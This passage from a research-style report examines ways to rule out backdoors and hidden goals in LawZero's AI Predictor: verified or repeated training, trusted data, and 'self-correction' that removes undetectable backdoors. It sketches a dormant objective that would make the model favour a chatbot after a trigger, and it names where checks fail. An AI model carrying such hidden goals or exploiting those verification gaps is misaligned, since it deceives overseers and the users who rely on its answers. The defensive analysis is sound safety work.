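The regulator could instead repeat the training from a complete log of the code, data and random numbers, then compare the weights. This takes about as much computation as the original training. The hardware must also perform every calculation in the same order, since rounding differences can otherwise change the result. Repeating only a sample of the training takes less computation but is much less informative. If the log divides training into 1,000 segments and the regulator repeats 50 of them, a change made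 in a single segment has only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

A correct training run can still lead to a compromised product. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes attacks in which the software that prepares a finished network for use reinserts a backdoor, or the chip contains a dormant one. The survey recommends builds that other people can reproduce exactly, with a chain of digital fingerprints linking each file to the next. It also recommends diverse double-compiling, in which engineers rebuild a compiler using a second one and check that the results match.

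Trusted data excludes poisoned examples. Kaneko proved that a secret key doesn't protect an attacker who uses such examples. LawZero's design gives some protection even if a few examples are bad, because it records most text only as claims that someone made. Bengio and colleagues say that the design doesn't rule out attacks that affect the data as a whole or the system that labels it.

| Hidden behaviour | Verified random numbers | Proof or repetition of the training run | Trusted data |
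|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in random first-layer weights | Exclude it | Excludes it only if the random numbers are verified too | No effect |
| Signature checks, obfuscated programs and other later changes to the weights | No effect | Excludes it | No effect |
| Poisoned training examples | No effect | No effect | Excludes it |
| Backdoors inserted by software or chips after training | No effect | Excludes it only if the regulator also verifies the software and chips | No effect |
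| Goals that ordinary training produces | No effect | No effect | May reduce the risk |

The last row is the most important for LawZero. A perfectly verified run proves that LawZero followed its recipe, but not that the recipe produces a Predictor without goals. Similarly, Goldwasser and colleagues argue that verification works well when a customer knows exactly what training to run and only lacks the computers, but is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the contractor to design the training.

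### Removing hidden behaviour without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s called self-correction. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the sum, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user wants 37 + 85, which should give 22, but worries that this is one of the bad inputs. So the user picks a random number, such as 58, and asks the program for 37 + 58, which is 95, and 85 − 58, which is 27. The user then asks for 95 + 27, and the program returns 22. The chance that all three answers are right is about 61%. If the user repeats this with 101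 random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will be right about 99% of the time.

In self-correction, the user never asks the program the original question, so its answer to that question doesn't matter. Randomised smoothing instead adds small random changes to the input and combines the answers, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting every answer near that input. Each question in self-correction looks like a typical random input, so an attacker would have to make the network wrong on many typical inputs, and it would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

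#### Functions for which the method works

In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that self-correction works for a few kinds of problem. In each, the inputs must be spread evenly over a known set, and the true answers must nearly follow a certain type of rule.

The simplest case is a linear rule. To correct the answer for one input, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it. Suppose the network outputs 26 at a distance of 8 from the input and 30 at a distance of 10 in the same direction. The output rises by 2 for each unit of distance, so the answer at the input itself should be 10. A backdoor might make the network output 90 there, but that wouldn't affect the correction because the defender never runs the network on that input. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

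Small errors grow along the line. If the network had output 26.1 and 29.9, the corrected answer would be 10.9. In the basic theorem, the margin of error can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the network must be within 0.00005 of the truth on most inputs for the corrected answer to be within 0.1. An attacker can also choose where in that margin the corrected answer falls. A second version of the method removes this systematic bias and makes errors grow less, but it requires some correctly labelled examples.

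The same approach works for polynomials, with more points on each line and much faster growth in the error.

The third type covers rules with yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees. Any such rule is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method works only if every parity in the sum has a sizeable weight. The defender queries the suspect network to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. This produces a new network that is practically the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

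This requires the original network to be very accurate. If the true rule is a tree with at most three questions per input, the theorem applies only if the network is wrong on at most about 1 input in 2,300. For ten questions, the limit is about 1 in 38 million.

The proofs hold regardless of how the suspect network works or who made it, even if the attacker chooses the trigger. The defender can measure the network's accuracy with random examples. The only security assumption is that the true answers follow a rule of the right type. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the method can't work for everything. If the true answers have no structure, the answer to one question reveals nothing about another, so the defender might as well train a new network.

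#### Whether it could work for the Predictor

Self-correction would be best at removing goals that affect very few queries, where the training argument is weakest. It could remove a dormant objective even if nobody knew its trigger or had found it in the weights.

But the objective must continue to affect only a few of the random questions. If the Predictor began to protect its favoured chatbot when a certain company went bankrupt, most questions about the chatbot might then get distorted answers, and combining several answers would only reproduce the distortion. LawZero would have to keep measuring the Predictor's accuracy after release, which is difficult for harms that nobody observes.

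The larger obstacle is that nobody has a suitable rule for questions in ordinary language. LawZero could correct the answer to "Would this procedure yield a deadly toxin?" only if it knew how to calculate the right answer from the answers to randomly chosen questions about other procedures.

Research since 2024 has made self-correction easier to apply to mathematical functions. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (December 2024) presents a system that discovers the relations self-correction needs, including one for the sigmoid, a function that many networks use to turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (November 2026) uses self-correction to evaluate models with limited labelled data, but notes that the method typically requires assumptions about the input distribution.

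*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to remove backdoors from a language model by changing its weights, but someone has to identify the trigger first. Its experiments cover a limited set of artificial backdoors and leave open whether further training could bring one back, as happened with the pirate-speaking models described earlier.

### What each kind of evidence still assumes

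In the last column, (a) is the claim that a trace exists, (b) that an auditor can find it, and (d) that these claims hold for ordinary training.

| Evidence | What it needs | Cost | Version of the premise it still uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from consequence-invariant training | Small values of C_bad and R_shell, and a harm that takes many errors or very large ones | No rewards for real-world outcomes, and no starting from an existing language model | A stronger form of (a), restricted to ordinary training as in (d). Testing R_shell by search also needs (b) |
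| Verified training | A fixed recipe, random numbers from a trusted source, and trusted data, software and chips | Much more computation than training alone, or a second training run | None for planted backdoors. It gives no evidence about goals that the recipe itself produces |
| Removal without detection | True answers that follow a known type of rule, and high accuracy on random inputs | Several queries for each answer or a rebuilt network, and often larger errors | None for behaviour that stays rare. For common distortions it needs (b), because an accuracy test has to reveal them |
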